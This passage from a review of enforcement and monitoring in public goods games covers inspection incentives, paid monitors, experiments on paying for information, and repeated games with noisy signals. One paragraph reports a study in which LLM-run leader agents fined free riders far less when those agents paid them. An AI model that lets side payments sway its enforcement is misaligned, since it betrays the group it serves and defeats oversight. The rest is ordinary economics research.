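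Heavier fines reduce free riding here, although they had no effect with a single inspector on a fixed reward. If the fine doubles to 60, the chance of a check falls to 20%. Duplicate checks then become rarer and each check becomes more useful, so free riding in a group of four falls from 28% to 23%.

These results assume that a detection is worth 15 tokens to every other member, whatever the group's size. In a group of four that comes to 45 tokens, more than the fine could cover. If the others instead share a single reward of 15, as Weissing and Ostrom's waiting farmers share the benefit of catching a thief, free riding rises much faster with group size, from 20% in a group of two to 52% in a group of three and 84% in a group of four. In a group of five, free riding is certain, because members still check occasionally but too rarely to deter anyone. In a group of seven, nobody has any reason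 to check.

A group can avoid the duplication by leaving the checking to one person. If a detection is again worth 15 to each member and only one of them checks, free riding returns to 20%, and nobody else would gain by checking too. The arrangement is unfair to the checker, who breaks even on average, while in a group of four the other two each gain 1.2 tokens a round from the checker's detections. As in the volunteer's dilemma, identical members have no obvious way to decide who should check.

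### When one member is the obvious enforcer

A visible difference between members can determine who pays. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, tested this on 252 students in Zurich. In each round, one member of a group could steal 50 units from each of the others. Any victim could then pay to sanction the thief, which returned the money to all the victims. Each group had two or five victims, and the experimenters formed new groups and reassigned the roles every round.

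In some groups, sanctioning cost every victim 25. In the others, it cost one victim 25 and the rest 35. With equal costs, the victims face the volunteer's dilemma, whose mixed equilibrium gives the predictions below. With unequal costs, Przepiorka and Diekmann expected the victim with the lower cost to act alone. The figures come from the first 15 rounds, when a sanctioned thief only had to return the money:

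| Victims who sanctioned | Two victims, predicted | Two victims, observed | Five victims, predicted | Five victims, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 50% | 47% | 16% | 24% |
| Unequal costs, the low-cost victim | 100% | 88% | 100% | 73% |

When costs were equal, each victim acted much less often in groups with five victims than in groups with two, but at least one victim acted about as often in both. If victims acted independently at the observed rates, at least one would act roughly 72% of the time with two victims and 75% with five.

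When costs were unequal, the other victims almost always left the sanctioning to the low-cost victim, and groups recovered their money significantly more often than when costs were equal. No victim in the unequal-cost groups could sanction more cheaply than victims in the equal-cost groups, and most had to pay more, so the groups did better because sanctioning was a worse option for all but one victim. It is still unclear whether victims responded to the costs or used the difference as a signal of who should sanction.

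The low-cost victims were significantly less active in the larger groups, which Przepiorka and Diekmann had not expected. But in the last five of the 15 rounds, their rates were 90% and 84%, and the difference was no longer significant. The players may have needed time to notice who had the lower cost, though the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data.

In a second set of 15 rounds, a sanctioned thief also lost 60 units. Theft fell sharply, and in the larger groups it was significantly lower when costs were unequal, apparently because thieves had more to fear when one victim was the obvious enforcer. All the victims could see the theft, so the experiment shows how people share the work of punishing a known offender, but searching for a hidden one has a less certain return.

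The problem also disappears if enforcement costs nothing. In 1989, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen analysed a repeated game in which a single vote is enough to expel a cheat for one round, and voting is free. In their solution, as the FAO chapter describes it, everyone cooperates until the last round and votes to expel anyone who cheats or fails to vote against a cheat. Expulsion in the last round still hurts, so the threat works even though the game has a known end. The members must be able to see both who cheated and how everyone voted, so this solution does little for a group that cannot verify contributions.

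### Paying a specialist

A group that hires a specialist monitor must find a way to keep the monitor working. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed in 1972 that the monitor should keep whatever is left after the members have been paid, so that lax monitoring reduces the monitor's own income. The monitor also hires the members and replaces those who shirk. They used this argument to explain why firms have owners.

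Suppose that in the token game an owner receives everything the common account produces, which is 32 tokens for each full contribution. The owner pays each member 28 tokens unless a check, which costs 3 tokens, shows that the member withheld. If the owner and members choose simultaneously, the owner checks 71% of the time, members withhold 11% of the time, and the owner makes about 0.6 tokens per member. Ownership does not remove the inspector's dilemma, because a check on an honest member still wastes 3 tokens.

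Ownership removes a monitor's incentive to let people free ride in order to catch them. An owner who could commit to checking slightly more than 71% of the time would face no free riding and make about 1.9 tokens per member. At a slightly lower rate, everyone would withhold, and the owner would lose heavily because free riders who escaped a check would collect 28 tokens without contributing. An inspector paid through detection rewards would choose the lower rate so that there would be free riders to catch.

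Ownership also requires a product that somebody can collect and sell, such as a factory's output. Nobody can own the surplus from clean air or a safer street.

*Gun for hire* (Andreoni and Gee, 2012) studies a cheaper specialist, with a role like that of a building superintendent or team captain. This "hired gun" punishes only the member who complies least, and only enough that the member would have preferred to be second from last.

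Suppose three members of the token game contribute 20 and the fourth contributes 15, saving 3 tokens. Such a rule might fine the fourth member slightly more than 3 tokens, which would make holding back unprofitable. If all four contribute 10, they tie for last and each pays a small fine. Any of them could avoid it by contributing 11, at a net cost of 0.6 tokens, and the other three would then have the same reason to contribute more. Contributions therefore rise until everyone gives 20 and nobody is fined. Full contribution is the only equilibrium, whereas a fine on the whole group also allows an equilibrium in which nobody contributes.

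*Gun For Hire* (Andreoni and Gee 2011), an earlier version of the article, reports that subjects paid for this enforcer more than 70% of the time. The enforcer raised the group's welfare by 15% to 40%, mostly because members no longer spent money on punishing one another. Second-order free riding is useful in this case because the punishment that people stopped providing had been doing more harm than good.

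The hired gun has to know who contributed least. If records wrongly showed one contribution in ten as a non-contribution, as in Ambrus and Greiner's experiments, a group of four in which everyone contributed fully would have at least one false record in 34% of rounds. The enforcer would then fine an honest member, who could not have avoided the fine by contributing more.

### Testing the monitor

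When only an inspector can discover who contributed, the group has to trust the inspector's reports. An inspector who expects everyone to contribute can skip the checks and report that all is well. David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) solves this problem by having the organiser secretly ask a member to shirk from time to time and pay the inspector for reporting it.

Suppose the organiser of the token game tells the inspector to check a member in 41% of rounds, and asks that member to withhold in 5% of rounds without telling the inspector which ones. Each check costs the inspector 3 tokens, so a reward of slightly more than 60 for reporting a requested free rider makes checking worthwhile. The organiser also charges the inspector 4 tokens for reporting free riding that nobody requested, which makes it unprofitable to accuse people without checking.

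If members normally do as the organiser asks, that charge doesn't discourage the inspector from reporting real free riders. The inspector can't tell them from members who were asked to withhold. Anyone who withholds has probably been asked to, so the inspector reports them and expects the reward. When a member is a real free rider, the organiser knows there was no request and fines the member 30. A 41% chance of this fine is enough to make members contribute unless the organiser asks them not to.

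Each round, the scheme costs the group about 0.6 tokens per member for the requested free riding and 1.2 for the checks. The organiser can reduce the cost of the free riding by requesting it less often, but each reward must then be larger. If requests fall to 1% of rounds, the group loses 0.12 tokens, but the reward must rise to 300. With no requests, the inspector would stop checking. The partners in Legros and Matthews's model face the same trade-off between efficiency and the size of the payments.

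The scheme depends on members keeping requests secret, but a member who has received one could tell the inspector about it in return for a share of the 60 tokens. The inspector could then claim the reward without checking anyone. A real free rider could also pay the inspector to stay silent.

*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) studied groups of five agents, each run by a large language model, in which one agent led and could fine the others, and the others could offer it money. Leaders run by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and told only to maximise their own payoff fined free riders an average of 7.7 points when the free riders had offered nothing, but 1.8 when they had offered a payment. Telling these leaders to put the group's earnings first did not remove the gap. Publishing the offers and fines did not reliably help either, and it reduced the group's earnings when one agent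 always withheld its contribution and offered the leader a single point.

### When do punishers survive?

In evolutionary models of second-order free riding, people copy those who earn more, so the habits that earn more spread. Punishers seem bound to disappear. Contributors who never punish earn more than punishers while free riders are present. When free riders are absent, the two earn the same, so chance alone can replace punishers with contributors who don't punish. Free riders can then return unpunished.

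Paying guards through a tax avoids part of this problem, because contributors can't leave the cost to their neighbours. Breen and Tavoni, in *Guards vs Vigilantes*, compared tax-funded guards with users who punish one another for taking too much from a shared resource. Guards could prevent overuse under a wider range of conditions, but they could also lock the group into an outcome where everyone overuses the resource and pays fines too small to deter them.

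Punishers may also last longer if they punish selectively. In Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki's *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (2025), simulated players on a grid play with their four nearest neighbours. Some punishers always impose the same fine, while others double both the fine and their own cost when at least half of the group contributes. The second type saves money where free riders dominate and punishes hard at the edges of cooperative areas, where a free rider is most likely to copy a contributor.

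Populations with these selective punishers got rid of free riders at basic fines about 15% lower than populations whose punishers doubled the fine in uncooperative groups instead. The real saving is smaller, because the selective punishers doubled the basic fine in cooperative groups. In one case the basic fine needed was 0.46 of a contribution, so they imposed 0.92 in those groups. Free riders took over under either rule when punishing cost more than about 0.7 of a contribution and the return on contributions was low.

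Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, found conditions under which punishers do well without such selectivity. They studied a population in which random groups play a public goods game and the return on contributions depends on who is in the group. In the long run, only the returns in groups made up entirely of punishers, or entirely of contributors who don't punish, affect how common each type is. If those two returns are equal, punishers are more common than contributors who don't punish, provided that a fine lowers the target's payoff more than the punisher's.

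For a population of 100 that plays in groups of five with a marginal per capita return of 0.4, their formula implies that natural selection favours punishers if the fine exceeds the cost of imposing it by about 31% of a contribution. This escape from second-order free riding depends on the assumption that new types appear so rarely that the population never contains more than two at once. Contributors who don't punish therefore never meet punishers while free riders are around, the only time they would save money by leaving the punishment to others. The results also assume that earnings only slightly influence whom people copy.

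*Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2025) instead models interactions among all three types. Players have public reputations and decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to help a partner. A "reciprocator" helps after receiving help in the previous round. Otherwise, they help partners with a good reputation and punish those with a bad one. The second type never helps, and the third always helps but never punishes.

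In this model, the presence of some free riders helps protect reciprocators from being replaced by unconditional helpers. Unconditional helpers get a bad reputation because they break the rule by helping free riders. Reciprocators then punish them too, so they gain no advantage by saving the resources that punishment uses. Without free riders, unconditional helpers would keep their good reputation and could gradually replace the reciprocators. The stable outcome is therefore a mixture of reciprocators and free riders, although a population that starts with too few reciprocators ends up with only free riders.

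Without punishment, the share of reciprocators in the mixture is (*b* − 2*c*)/(*b* − *c*), where *c* is the cost of helping and *b* is the benefit to the partner. If the benefit is five times the cost, three quarters of the population are reciprocators. Punishment raises their share. It also raises average payoffs if helping is valuable enough and punishment does enough damage relative to its cost. The mixture still survives if following the more complicated rule has a small cost. A simpler strategy that punishes but doesn't pass on help is outcompeted by unconditional helpers.

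In Sasaki and Uchida's model, everyone knows everyone else's reputation and nobody makes mistakes. Reciprocators therefore get for free the information that a group with hidden contributions would have to pay for. The model shows how a population can keep its punishers once it knows who deserves punishment, but it does not address who would pay for that information.

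## Will people pay to find out who contributed?

When experimenters have put a price on finding out who the free riders are, many people have paid it. Selfish players in a game with a known end would not pay for this information, since they would not pay to punish the free riders.

### Buying a better signal

Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni (2019), in *Trigger-Happy or Precisionist?*, had 240 people in Hamburg play a version of the four-member token game in fixed groups for 20 rounds. In each round, members received 22 tokens and could contribute up to 20. Each member then saw a signal of what each of the others had contributed and could spend tokens to punish them, with each token spent taking three from the target.

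The signal was correct 50% of the time and otherwise showed a random incorrect amount. Before contributing, a member could buy one unit of accuracy, which made the signals correct 75% of the time, or two units, which made them always correct. A unit cost 0.2 tokens in half of the 60 groups and 1 token in the rest. At each price, purchases were private in half of the groups, while in the other half members saw what everyone had bought before deciding how much to contribute.

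### Two reasons to pay for accuracy

A member who wants to enforce contributions might pay for more accurate signals in order to spend less on punishment. Poor signals require heavier penalties, some of which fall on contributors. Suppose an enforcer wants to make one selfish player contribute all 20 tokens. If signals are right half the time, the enforcer will spend just over 2 tokens a round punishing that player for shortfalls that never happened. This waste falls to about 0.7 tokens when signals are right 75% of the time. It disappears when signals are exact, because the threat of punishment is then enough to make the player contribute.

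The first unit of accuracy therefore saves about twice as much as the second. At a price of 1 token, this enforcer should buy the first unit but not the second. A lone enforcer facing three selfish players should buy both, and three enforcers sharing the punishment of one selfish player should buy neither.

Other people may dislike punishing the wrong person or letting a free rider escape. Each unit lowers the chance of a wrong signal by 25 percentage points, so if the first unit is worth its price to them, the second is too, and they should buy two units or none.

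Almost everyone in Hamburg bought two units or none. The choices at the high price are more informative, because at the low price of 0.2 tokens all the enforcers described above would buy both units just to save on punishment. Single units were rare at the high price too, which suggests that people cared about avoiding mistakes. They may also have preferred certainty to a signal that was right 75% of the time, regardless of how they planned to use the information.

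These were the averages per member and round. The last column shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation groups kept after paying for information and punishment:

| Price of a unit | Purchases | Units bought | Contribution | Tokens spent on punishing | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Private | 1.04 | 14.73 | 1.01 | 39% |
| 0.2 | Public | 1.18 | 15.30 | 0.76 | 49% |
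| 1 | Private | 0.62 | 12.72 | 1.50 | 9% |
| 1 | Public | 0.47 | 9.35 | 0.76 | 17% |

Since hardly anyone bought just one unit, members must have bought exact signals slightly more than half the time at the low price and between a quarter and a third of the time at the high price. Demand only halved when the price rose fivefold, so members spent more on information in total at the high price. They bought more if they had contributed more in the previous round, or if contributions in their group had varied widely.

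Only 14% of members who bought no information in a round punished anybody in that round, compared with 45% of those who bought some. Some of the people who punished on signals that were right only half the time in Grechenig and colleagues' experiment might therefore have checked first if they had been able to. But the difference arises partly because members who plan to punish have more use for accurate signals and so are more likely to buy them.

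Misdirected punishment continued even when signals were accurate. Some buyers punished people they knew had contributed more than the buyers themselves had, especially when information was expensive. Nicklisch and colleagues suggest that groups with many free riders may have had no shared standard, so free riders resented being punished and retaliated against those they suspected of punishing them.

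### Visible monitoring as a warning

A member who sees others buying information may expect punishment and contribute more, which Nicklisch and colleagues call a warning effect. In the Hamburg groups with public purchases, members contributed about 1.4 tokens more for each additional unit the other three had bought on average, controlling for everyone's contributions in the previous round.

When the other members can see that someone has bought information about who contributed, the purchase solves part of the commitment problem that inspectors face, because the buyer has already paid. The others still have to guess whether the buyer will punish.

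When purchases were public, groups contributed 6 tokens more at the low price than at the high one, a significant difference, but when purchases were private the difference was only 2 tokens and not significant. This is consistent with public purchases acting as a warning, since members who can see that nobody has bought information know that free riding is fairly safe.

This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Each condition had only 15 groups, and the price effect was not significantly larger with public purchases than with private ones. The 1.4-token relationship may also reflect some other factor that led members of certain groups both to monitor and to contribute.

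Making information purchases public did not increase them overall. A public purchase is more valuable as a warning, but it also shows other members that they can leave the monitoring to somebody else. The buyer may also feel obliged to punish, which adds to the expense. Still, groups seem to have valued members who bought information, since they received slightly less punishment than non-buyers who had contributed the same amount.

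### Who gains from the information?

Groups kept about 31 percentage points more of the possible gain when information was cheap. Spending on information explains little of this difference, because members spent at most about 0.6 tokens a round on it, out of a possible gain of 12. Punishment reduced the gain far more. In the groups with private purchases and a high price, contributions gained each member about 7.6 tokens a round, and punishment used up about 6 of them.

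Groups that bought more information did better. Comparing group averages, Nicklisch and colleagues estimated that a group where everyone always bought exact signals would keep 44 percentage points more of the possible gain than one where nobody bought any. Within a group, however, members who bought more tended to earn less than the others, since they paid for signals that benefited everyone.

Every group in Hamburg could buy information, so the experiment does not show how much that option helped. As a rough comparison, Grechenig and colleagues' groups kept between a third and a half of the gain without punishment, but about a tenth when members could punish each other based on signals that were right only half the time and that nobody could improve. Cheap information may therefore have done little more than undo the harm that punishment does when signals are poor, and expensive information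 barely did that.

### When the fee also buys the right to punish

*Getting Punishment Right* (Page, Putterman and Garcia, 2008) reports an earlier experiment in which group members could punish only if they had paid to see what the others contributed. Students at Brown University played in fixed groups of four for 20 rounds, with 10 experimental dollars in each round and a return of 0.4. After contributing, a member could pay 1 dollar to see what each of the others had given, and could then take up to 10 dollars from them at no further cost.

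Students paid in 21% of rounds and punished someone 89% of the times they paid. In a second version, where the punisher had to give the confiscated money to another member, they paid in 24% of rounds and punished someone 95% of the times they paid. Paying bought both information and the power to punish, so these figures do not show how much students valued the information alone.

Even this modest demand deterred free riding. Members lost about 1.80 dollars to punishment for every dollar they contributed below the others' average, three times the 0.60 they gained by withholding it. In comparison groups, where information was free but each dollar of punishment cost the punisher 0.25, the loss was about 0.63 dollars. Contributions averaged 8.33 dollars with the fee and 7.09 in the comparison groups, but neither contributions nor earnings differed significantly.

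The fee also changed who punished. Most punishment of generous contributors came from low contributors, but most people who bought information were high contributors. The fee therefore kept out many of those who would have punished generosity. The Hamburg experiment did not show this benefit, perhaps because members there could punish without buying information.

### What happens at a high price?

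Jarke's *On the Economics of Transparency and Cooperation* (2013) reports a joint experiment with Timo Goeschl in which information about a partner's choice could cost as much as the contribution itself. In Heidelberg, 134 students played once in pairs. Each could keep 10 tokens or give them up so that the partner received 30. Each then received another 40 tokens and could spend up to 20 of them on punishment, with each token spent taking three from the partner. Players who paid a fee could choose different punishments for a partner who had given and one who had not. The others had to choose a single punishment, or none, without knowing what their partner had done.

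The last column shows how much more a player who kept the tokens lost to punishment, on average, than one who gave them:

| Fee | Looked and punished | Punished blindly | Did not punish | Extra loss from keeping the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 0% | 27% | 21 tokens |
| 5 | 21% | 12% | 67% | 6.5 tokens |
| 10 | 13% | 13% | 74% | 4.5 tokens |

A player gained 10 by keeping the tokens. Punishment made this unprofitable when information was free, but not when it carried either of the two fees. Most of the players who would have punished a free rider if information were free did not punish when there was a fee, and some punished without checking who had contributed. About 15% of those who did not pay the fee did this, close to the 14% of members in Hamburg who punished without paying for more accurate information.

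Cooperation nevertheless held up, with 82% of players giving their tokens when information was free, 73% at a fee of 5 and 76% at a fee of 10. Jarke found that players overestimated how much monitoring and punishment there would be. They played only once, so they could not learn that free riding would have earned them more. In a repeated game they might find out, and those who had contributed because of this mistake could then stop.

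### Neighbours or a patrol?

A group can leave monitoring to its members (peer monitoring), as when a neighbour reports illegal dumping, or organise it for everybody (group monitoring), as when the police patrol. DeAngelo and Gee (2020), in *Peers or police?*, compared the two. When the experimenters imposed monitoring, both kinds led to similar contributions. When participants could choose whether to have it, contributions stayed similar under peer monitoring, but groups failed to set up group monitoring and provided 44% less of the public good.

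Self-interest can explain the difference. In *Peers or Police?*, an earlier version of the article, DeAngelo and Gee (2018) report that free riders would not pay for group-level detection, since it could expose them too, but would pay to detect other free riders. Peer monitors in the experiment watched only the neighbour on their right, so free riders who paid to monitor were not paying to be watched themselves.

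Whether group monitoring fails also depends on how groups decide. Goeschl, Haberl and Soldà (2023), in *How to Organize Monitoring and Punishment*, note that DeAngelo and Gee required nearly everyone to agree. Under such a rule, a few free riders can block monitoring that most members want. If four people must all agree and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the group will approve monitoring only 41% of the time. A simple majority rule might have produced a much smaller drop.

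Goeschl and colleagues varied both who monitored and who punished in an online experiment. They analysed 932 participants in groups of four, who played five rounds with 10 tokens in each. A contribution of at least 8 tokens counted as compliant. Monitoring each member succeeded two thirds of the time. Only members exposed as non-compliant could lose a deposit of 6 tokens, so nobody could punish a compliant member.

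In some groups, members received an extra token and could keep it or pay it to learn the results. In others, everyone had to pay. Under peer punishment, each member who had paid could take 2 tokens from an exposed free rider at no cost. Under automatic punishment, an exposed free rider lost all 6 tokens if at least one member had paid. In the remaining groups, free riders lost the deposit only if they chose to give it up.

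| Who punishes | Members who chose to pay | Contribution, payment optional | Contribution, payment compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the free rider | 46% | 6.79 | 6.51 |
| Peers | 64% | 6.95 | 7.24 |
| Automatic | 50% | 7.92 | 7.81 |

Selfish players would not pay for monitoring under any of these rules. Withholding 8 tokens gains a member 4.8, while the expected penalty is at most 4, so no amount of monitoring could make them contribute. In practice, automatic punishment raised contributions well above the 6.57 tokens in groups without monitoring. Monitoring made no significant difference when only the free riders themselves could punish.

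Yet 46% of members paid even when they could do nothing to the people they learned about. Curiosity, or a wish to know whether to keep contributing, seems to account for much of the demand, since the power to punish raised it by only 18 percentage points. The extra token probably also encouraged people to pay, because the experimenters had provided it for that purpose.

Members paid for the information less often when punishment was automatic, although the information then had more effect. One payment was enough for the whole group, so each member could hope that somebody else would make it. This volunteer's dilemma did little harm, because if each member independently pays half the time, at least one person in a group of four pays 94% of the time. Making everyone pay therefore added almost no deterrence, and it cost each member about half a token more per round.

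### How far does the demand go?

The experiments are easier to compare when the fee is measured against a member's maximum possible contribution. For Hamburg, the fee in the table is the price of exact signals, assuming that nobody bought a single unit.

| Experiment | Fee as a share of the maximum contribution | How often people paid |
|---|---|---|
| Nicklisch and colleagues, low price | 2% | 52–59% |
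| Nicklisch and colleagues, high price | 10% | 24–31% |
| Page and colleagues | 10% | 21–24% |
| Goeschl and colleagues | 10% | 46–64% |
| Jarke, lower fee | 50% | 21% |
| Jarke, higher fee | 100% | 13% |

Some people buy information at every price tested, contrary to the prediction for selfish players, but most stop well before the fee approaches the value of the contribution. The fees were also small. Exact signals cost about 1 or 6 euro cents a round in Hamburg, and the fee at Brown was 7 US cents. Only Jarke's subjects faced fees of 50 cents or €1. Confronting a colleague or spending an evening going through the accounts is a much greater burden than paying these fees.

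The longest of these experiments lasted 20 rounds, which is too short to show whether people would keep paying for years. In Hamburg, purchases fell by 27% and punishment fell by half between the first and second halves of the game, while contributions held fairly steady until the last round. Groups may have needed less monitoring once members had learned what happened to free riders. But members who keep finding nothing wrong have the same reason to stop checking as an inspector who never catches anyone. Contributions could then continue for some time after monitoring stopped, until someone tested whether others were still checking.

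## Can repeated play replace verification?

People who will work together again can discourage free riding without finding out who contributed. They can agree to keep contributing while results are good and to stop if results are bad. A member who withholds then risks losing the benefits of future cooperation. But cooperation can also end when everybody has contributed, because results are sometimes bad anyway.

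The threat also depends on players expecting future rounds. If selfish players know which round is the last, the threat fails in that round and then in each earlier one, as the threat of peer punishment does. Klumpp argues in *Finitely Repeated Voluntary Provision of a Public Good* (2010) that a very small departure from selfishness can overturn this conclusion. Suppose players get a little satisfaction from contributing when others do. Small contributions are then an equilibrium even in the last round. The threat of losing them supports slightly larger contributions in the round before, which support still larger ones in earlier rounds. Contributions therefore start high and fall sharply near the end, as they often do in experiments. However, the model assumes that players see one another's contributions exactly.

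### Price wars without cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel whose firms restrict output to keep the price high. The high price is a public good for the firms, and a firm that secretly raises its output free rides on the others' restraint. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but the price is a noisy signal of the others' output because it also depends on random changes in demand that no firm can observe.

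The firms agree on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, they restrict output. If the price falls below it, they compete for a fixed number of periods as though they had no agreement, and then restrict output again. A firm that cheats earns more at first but makes a price war more likely. The cartel holds together if this risk outweighs the gain.

No firm cheats in this equilibrium, yet price wars still break out when demand is weak. The firms know that weak demand caused the low price, because they know that none of them had a reason to cheat. They carry out the price war anyway, since a firm that restricted output while the others competed would lose money. If they forgave low prices, cheating would become safe. Green and Porter argued that price wars may hold a cartel together, whereas economists had often interpreted them as failed attempts to form one.

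Evidence from a real cartel supports this only in part. *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) reviews studies of the Joint Executive Committee, a railway cartel of the 1880s. Glenn Ellison (1994) found that the firms behaved almost like a monopoly when they were colluding. But he estimated that the threat of price wars was too weak to deter cheating, and he found signs of secret price cuts, which Green and Porter's model does not predict.

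### The cost of error

The same reasoning shows how much a group loses by relying on a noisy result. Suppose cooperation is worth *u* to each member per round and withholding gains *g*. A bad outcome has probability *A* if everyone contributes and *B* if one member withholds. Let *P* be the future payoff that each member loses, on average, after a bad outcome. Withholding raises the chance of this loss by *B* − *A*, so it is unprofitable only if

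(*B* − *A*) × *P* ≥ *g*.

The smallest sufficient loss is *g*/(*B* − *A*). Members suffer it with probability *A* even when they all contribute. The best average value of cooperation per round, if the group treats all its members alike, is therefore

*u* − *gA*/(*B* − *A*).

In the four-member token game, *u* and *g* are both 12. If *A* is 0.1 and *B* is 0.4, a bad outcome must reduce each member's future payoffs by 40 tokens. These losses average 4 tokens per member per round, which reduces the value of cooperation from 12 to 8. If *B* is only 0.2, the necessary loss is 120 tokens and the average loss is 12, so cooperation is worth nothing.

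A group can create the right expected loss by deciding at random, after a bad outcome, whether to end cooperation for good. Suppose *B* is 0.4 and the game has a 90% chance of continuing after each round. Members then expect nine more rounds worth 8 tokens each, or 72 in total, so a 56% chance of ending cooperation gives them an expected loss of 40 tokens. If the chance of continuing is 99%, they have 792 tokens at stake and a 5% chance is enough. Patient members end cooperation less often but lose more when they do, so the average loss per round stays at 4 tokens. If the chance of continuing is below about 83%, even ending cooperation after every bad outcome is too small a threat.

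How much the group loses through error depends on the ratio of *B* to *A*. Halving both probabilities does not change this loss, because the group makes half as many mistakes but needs a punishment twice as large. In the token game, cooperation is worthwhile only if withholding more than doubles the chance of a bad outcome.

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) showed in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* that patient players can find it easier to cooperate when they learn their results later. Suppose the token-game group learns its results only after every second round and punishes only if both were bad. With *A* at 0.1 and *B* at 0.4, both are bad 1% of the time if everyone contributes and 4% of the time if someone withholds once. The loss needed to deter withholding rises to 400 tokens, but its average cost is 4 tokens every two rounds instead of every round, so cooperation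 is worth about 10 tokens. Members must not see the first result early, because after a good one they could safely withhold in the next round. They must also be patient enough for a loss of 400 tokens to be possible.

### Noisy signals in the laboratory

In an experiment with 240 undergraduates at Ohio State University, Aoyagi and Fréchette tested how noise affects cooperation. Pairs played a game in which each player earned 25 points per round if both cooperated and 16 if neither did. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 28 and the cooperator earned 15. After each round, the game had a 90% chance of continuing. When it ended, each player got a new partner.

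In most conditions, both players saw a number with random noise added. It averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had. The researchers did not show players their earnings until the game with that partner ended, so earnings could not reveal what the partner had done. In one further condition, players saw no signal, and in another they saw exact actions but changed partners every round.

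The gain from cooperation in this game is 9 points and the gain from defecting is 3. The formula above gives the same theoretical limits that Aoyagi and Fréchette calculated. The table shows these limits and the results as shares of the possible gain, leaving out the early rounds:

| What players saw | How much one defection raised the chance of a very low signal | Maximum in equilibrium | Observed |
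|---|---|---|---|
| Exact actions | – | 100% | 85% |
| Signal with low noise | 7.4 times | 95% | 77% |
| Signal with medium noise | 1.6 times | 49% | 70% |
| Signal with high noise | 1.2 times | 0% | 47% |
| No signal | – | 0% | 27% |
| Exact actions, new partner every round | – | 0% | 42% |

More noise reduced cooperation, as the theory predicts, and every difference between neighbouring noise levels was significant. Cooperation began at about the same level in all conditions, then rose with experience where an equilibrium could support it and fell where none could. But players cooperated less than the theoretical maximum when noise was low and more when it was high. Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that mistakes could explain both results, because a mistake usually lowers cooperation when players intend to cooperate and raises it when they don't. Aoyagi and Fréchette had also chosen payoffs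 that encourage cooperation. With the token game's stronger temptation to defect, the medium-noise signal could not support any cooperation in equilibrium.

Most players seem to have cooperated if the latest signal was above some threshold and defected otherwise. They therefore resumed cooperating as soon as the signal improved, whereas under the harshest theoretical strategies players never do. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) reports a follow-up experiment in which players were more lenient when information was noisy than when it was exact, which reduced the damage from errors.

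### Why large groups struggle

In a large group, one member's contribution has little effect on the result, so *B* is close to *A*. Suppose each member adds a random error of about 10 tokens to the group's total. These errors partly cancel out, so the error in the total is about 20 tokens in a group of four, 40 in a group of 16 and 100 in a group of 100. A missing contribution of 20 tokens becomes harder and harder to notice. If the group treats the worst tenth of totals as bad outcomes, and *u* and *g* stay at 12, the results are:

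| Members | Chance of a bad outcome if one withholds | Loss needed after a bad outcome | Value of cooperation per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 42 tokens | 7.8 tokens |
| 16 | 22% | 102 tokens | 1.8 tokens |
| 100 | 14% | 302 tokens | 0 |

A group can lose less to error by reacting only to extremely low totals, which are stronger evidence of free riding. If the group of four reacts only to the worst 1%, cooperation is worth 10.5 tokens per round, but the punishment must take about 146 tokens from each member. In the group of 100, even reacting only to the worst 0.1% would not make cooperation worthwhile.

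Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Repeated Games with Many Players*. As a group grows, cooperation breaks down unless its members' patience or the information they receive grows roughly in proportion. Random audits come close to the best use of limited information. In the token game, if members saw one randomly chosen contribution exactly in each round and stopped cooperating when it was missing, withholding would be unprofitable as long as they expected at least as many future rounds as the group has members. There would be no false alarms. A group of 100 would need to expect at least 100 more rounds, whereas no amount of patience makes cooperation worthwhile if the group reacts to the worst tenth of totals.

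### When the outcome shows who shirked

Ending cooperation is wasteful because it punishes everybody. If the result gives some evidence of who shirked, the group can instead shift payoffs from the suspect to the others. Suppose a public record marks contributors as free riders 10% of the time and real free riders 40% of the time, and each marked member pays 40 tokens, split among the other three. Withholding then gains 12 tokens and raises the average payment by 12, so a slightly larger payment deters it. If everybody contributes, each member pays 4 tokens per round on average and receives 4 from the others, so the group loses nothing to false alarms and cooperation is still worth the full 12 tokens. If someone refuses to pay, everyone can see it and cooperation can end.

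Under the folk theorem of repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extends this result to noisy public signals. Its main condition is that deviations by two different players must never produce the same pattern of signals. The signals need not be conclusive, because patient players can respond to statistical differences over many rounds.

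*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) shows what happens when this condition fails. Two partners work on a project in each period, and both see only whether it succeeds. The chance of success equals the sum of their efforts, up to a maximum of 1. Each partner gains 1 if the project succeeds and loses *qa*² by exerting effort *a*. A failure gives no evidence of which partner shirked, because their efforts affect the chance of success equally.

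If *q* is 2.8, partners who meet only once get an average payoff of 0.27 each, compared with 0.36 if they both worked at the efficient level. Repetition raises their average payoff to 0.30 at most. To reach 0.30, each partner makes an effort of 0.5 until the first failure, and then both return to the low effort of a single meeting. Their combined effort of 1 guarantees success, so a failure proves that somebody shirked, and they never punish by mistake. But they work harder than the efficient level of 0.36, which offsets most of the gain. If *q* is 3 or more, repetition doesn't help at all.

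Patience cannot raise this limit unless the partners do not discount the future at all, in which case full efficiency becomes possible. An employer and a worker have an easier problem if only the worker's effort is hidden, because whatever the worker loses after a failure can go to the employer. If two partners can both shirk, both must lose after a failure. The partners' problem is the repeated version of Holmstrom's problem with teams that share exactly what they produce.

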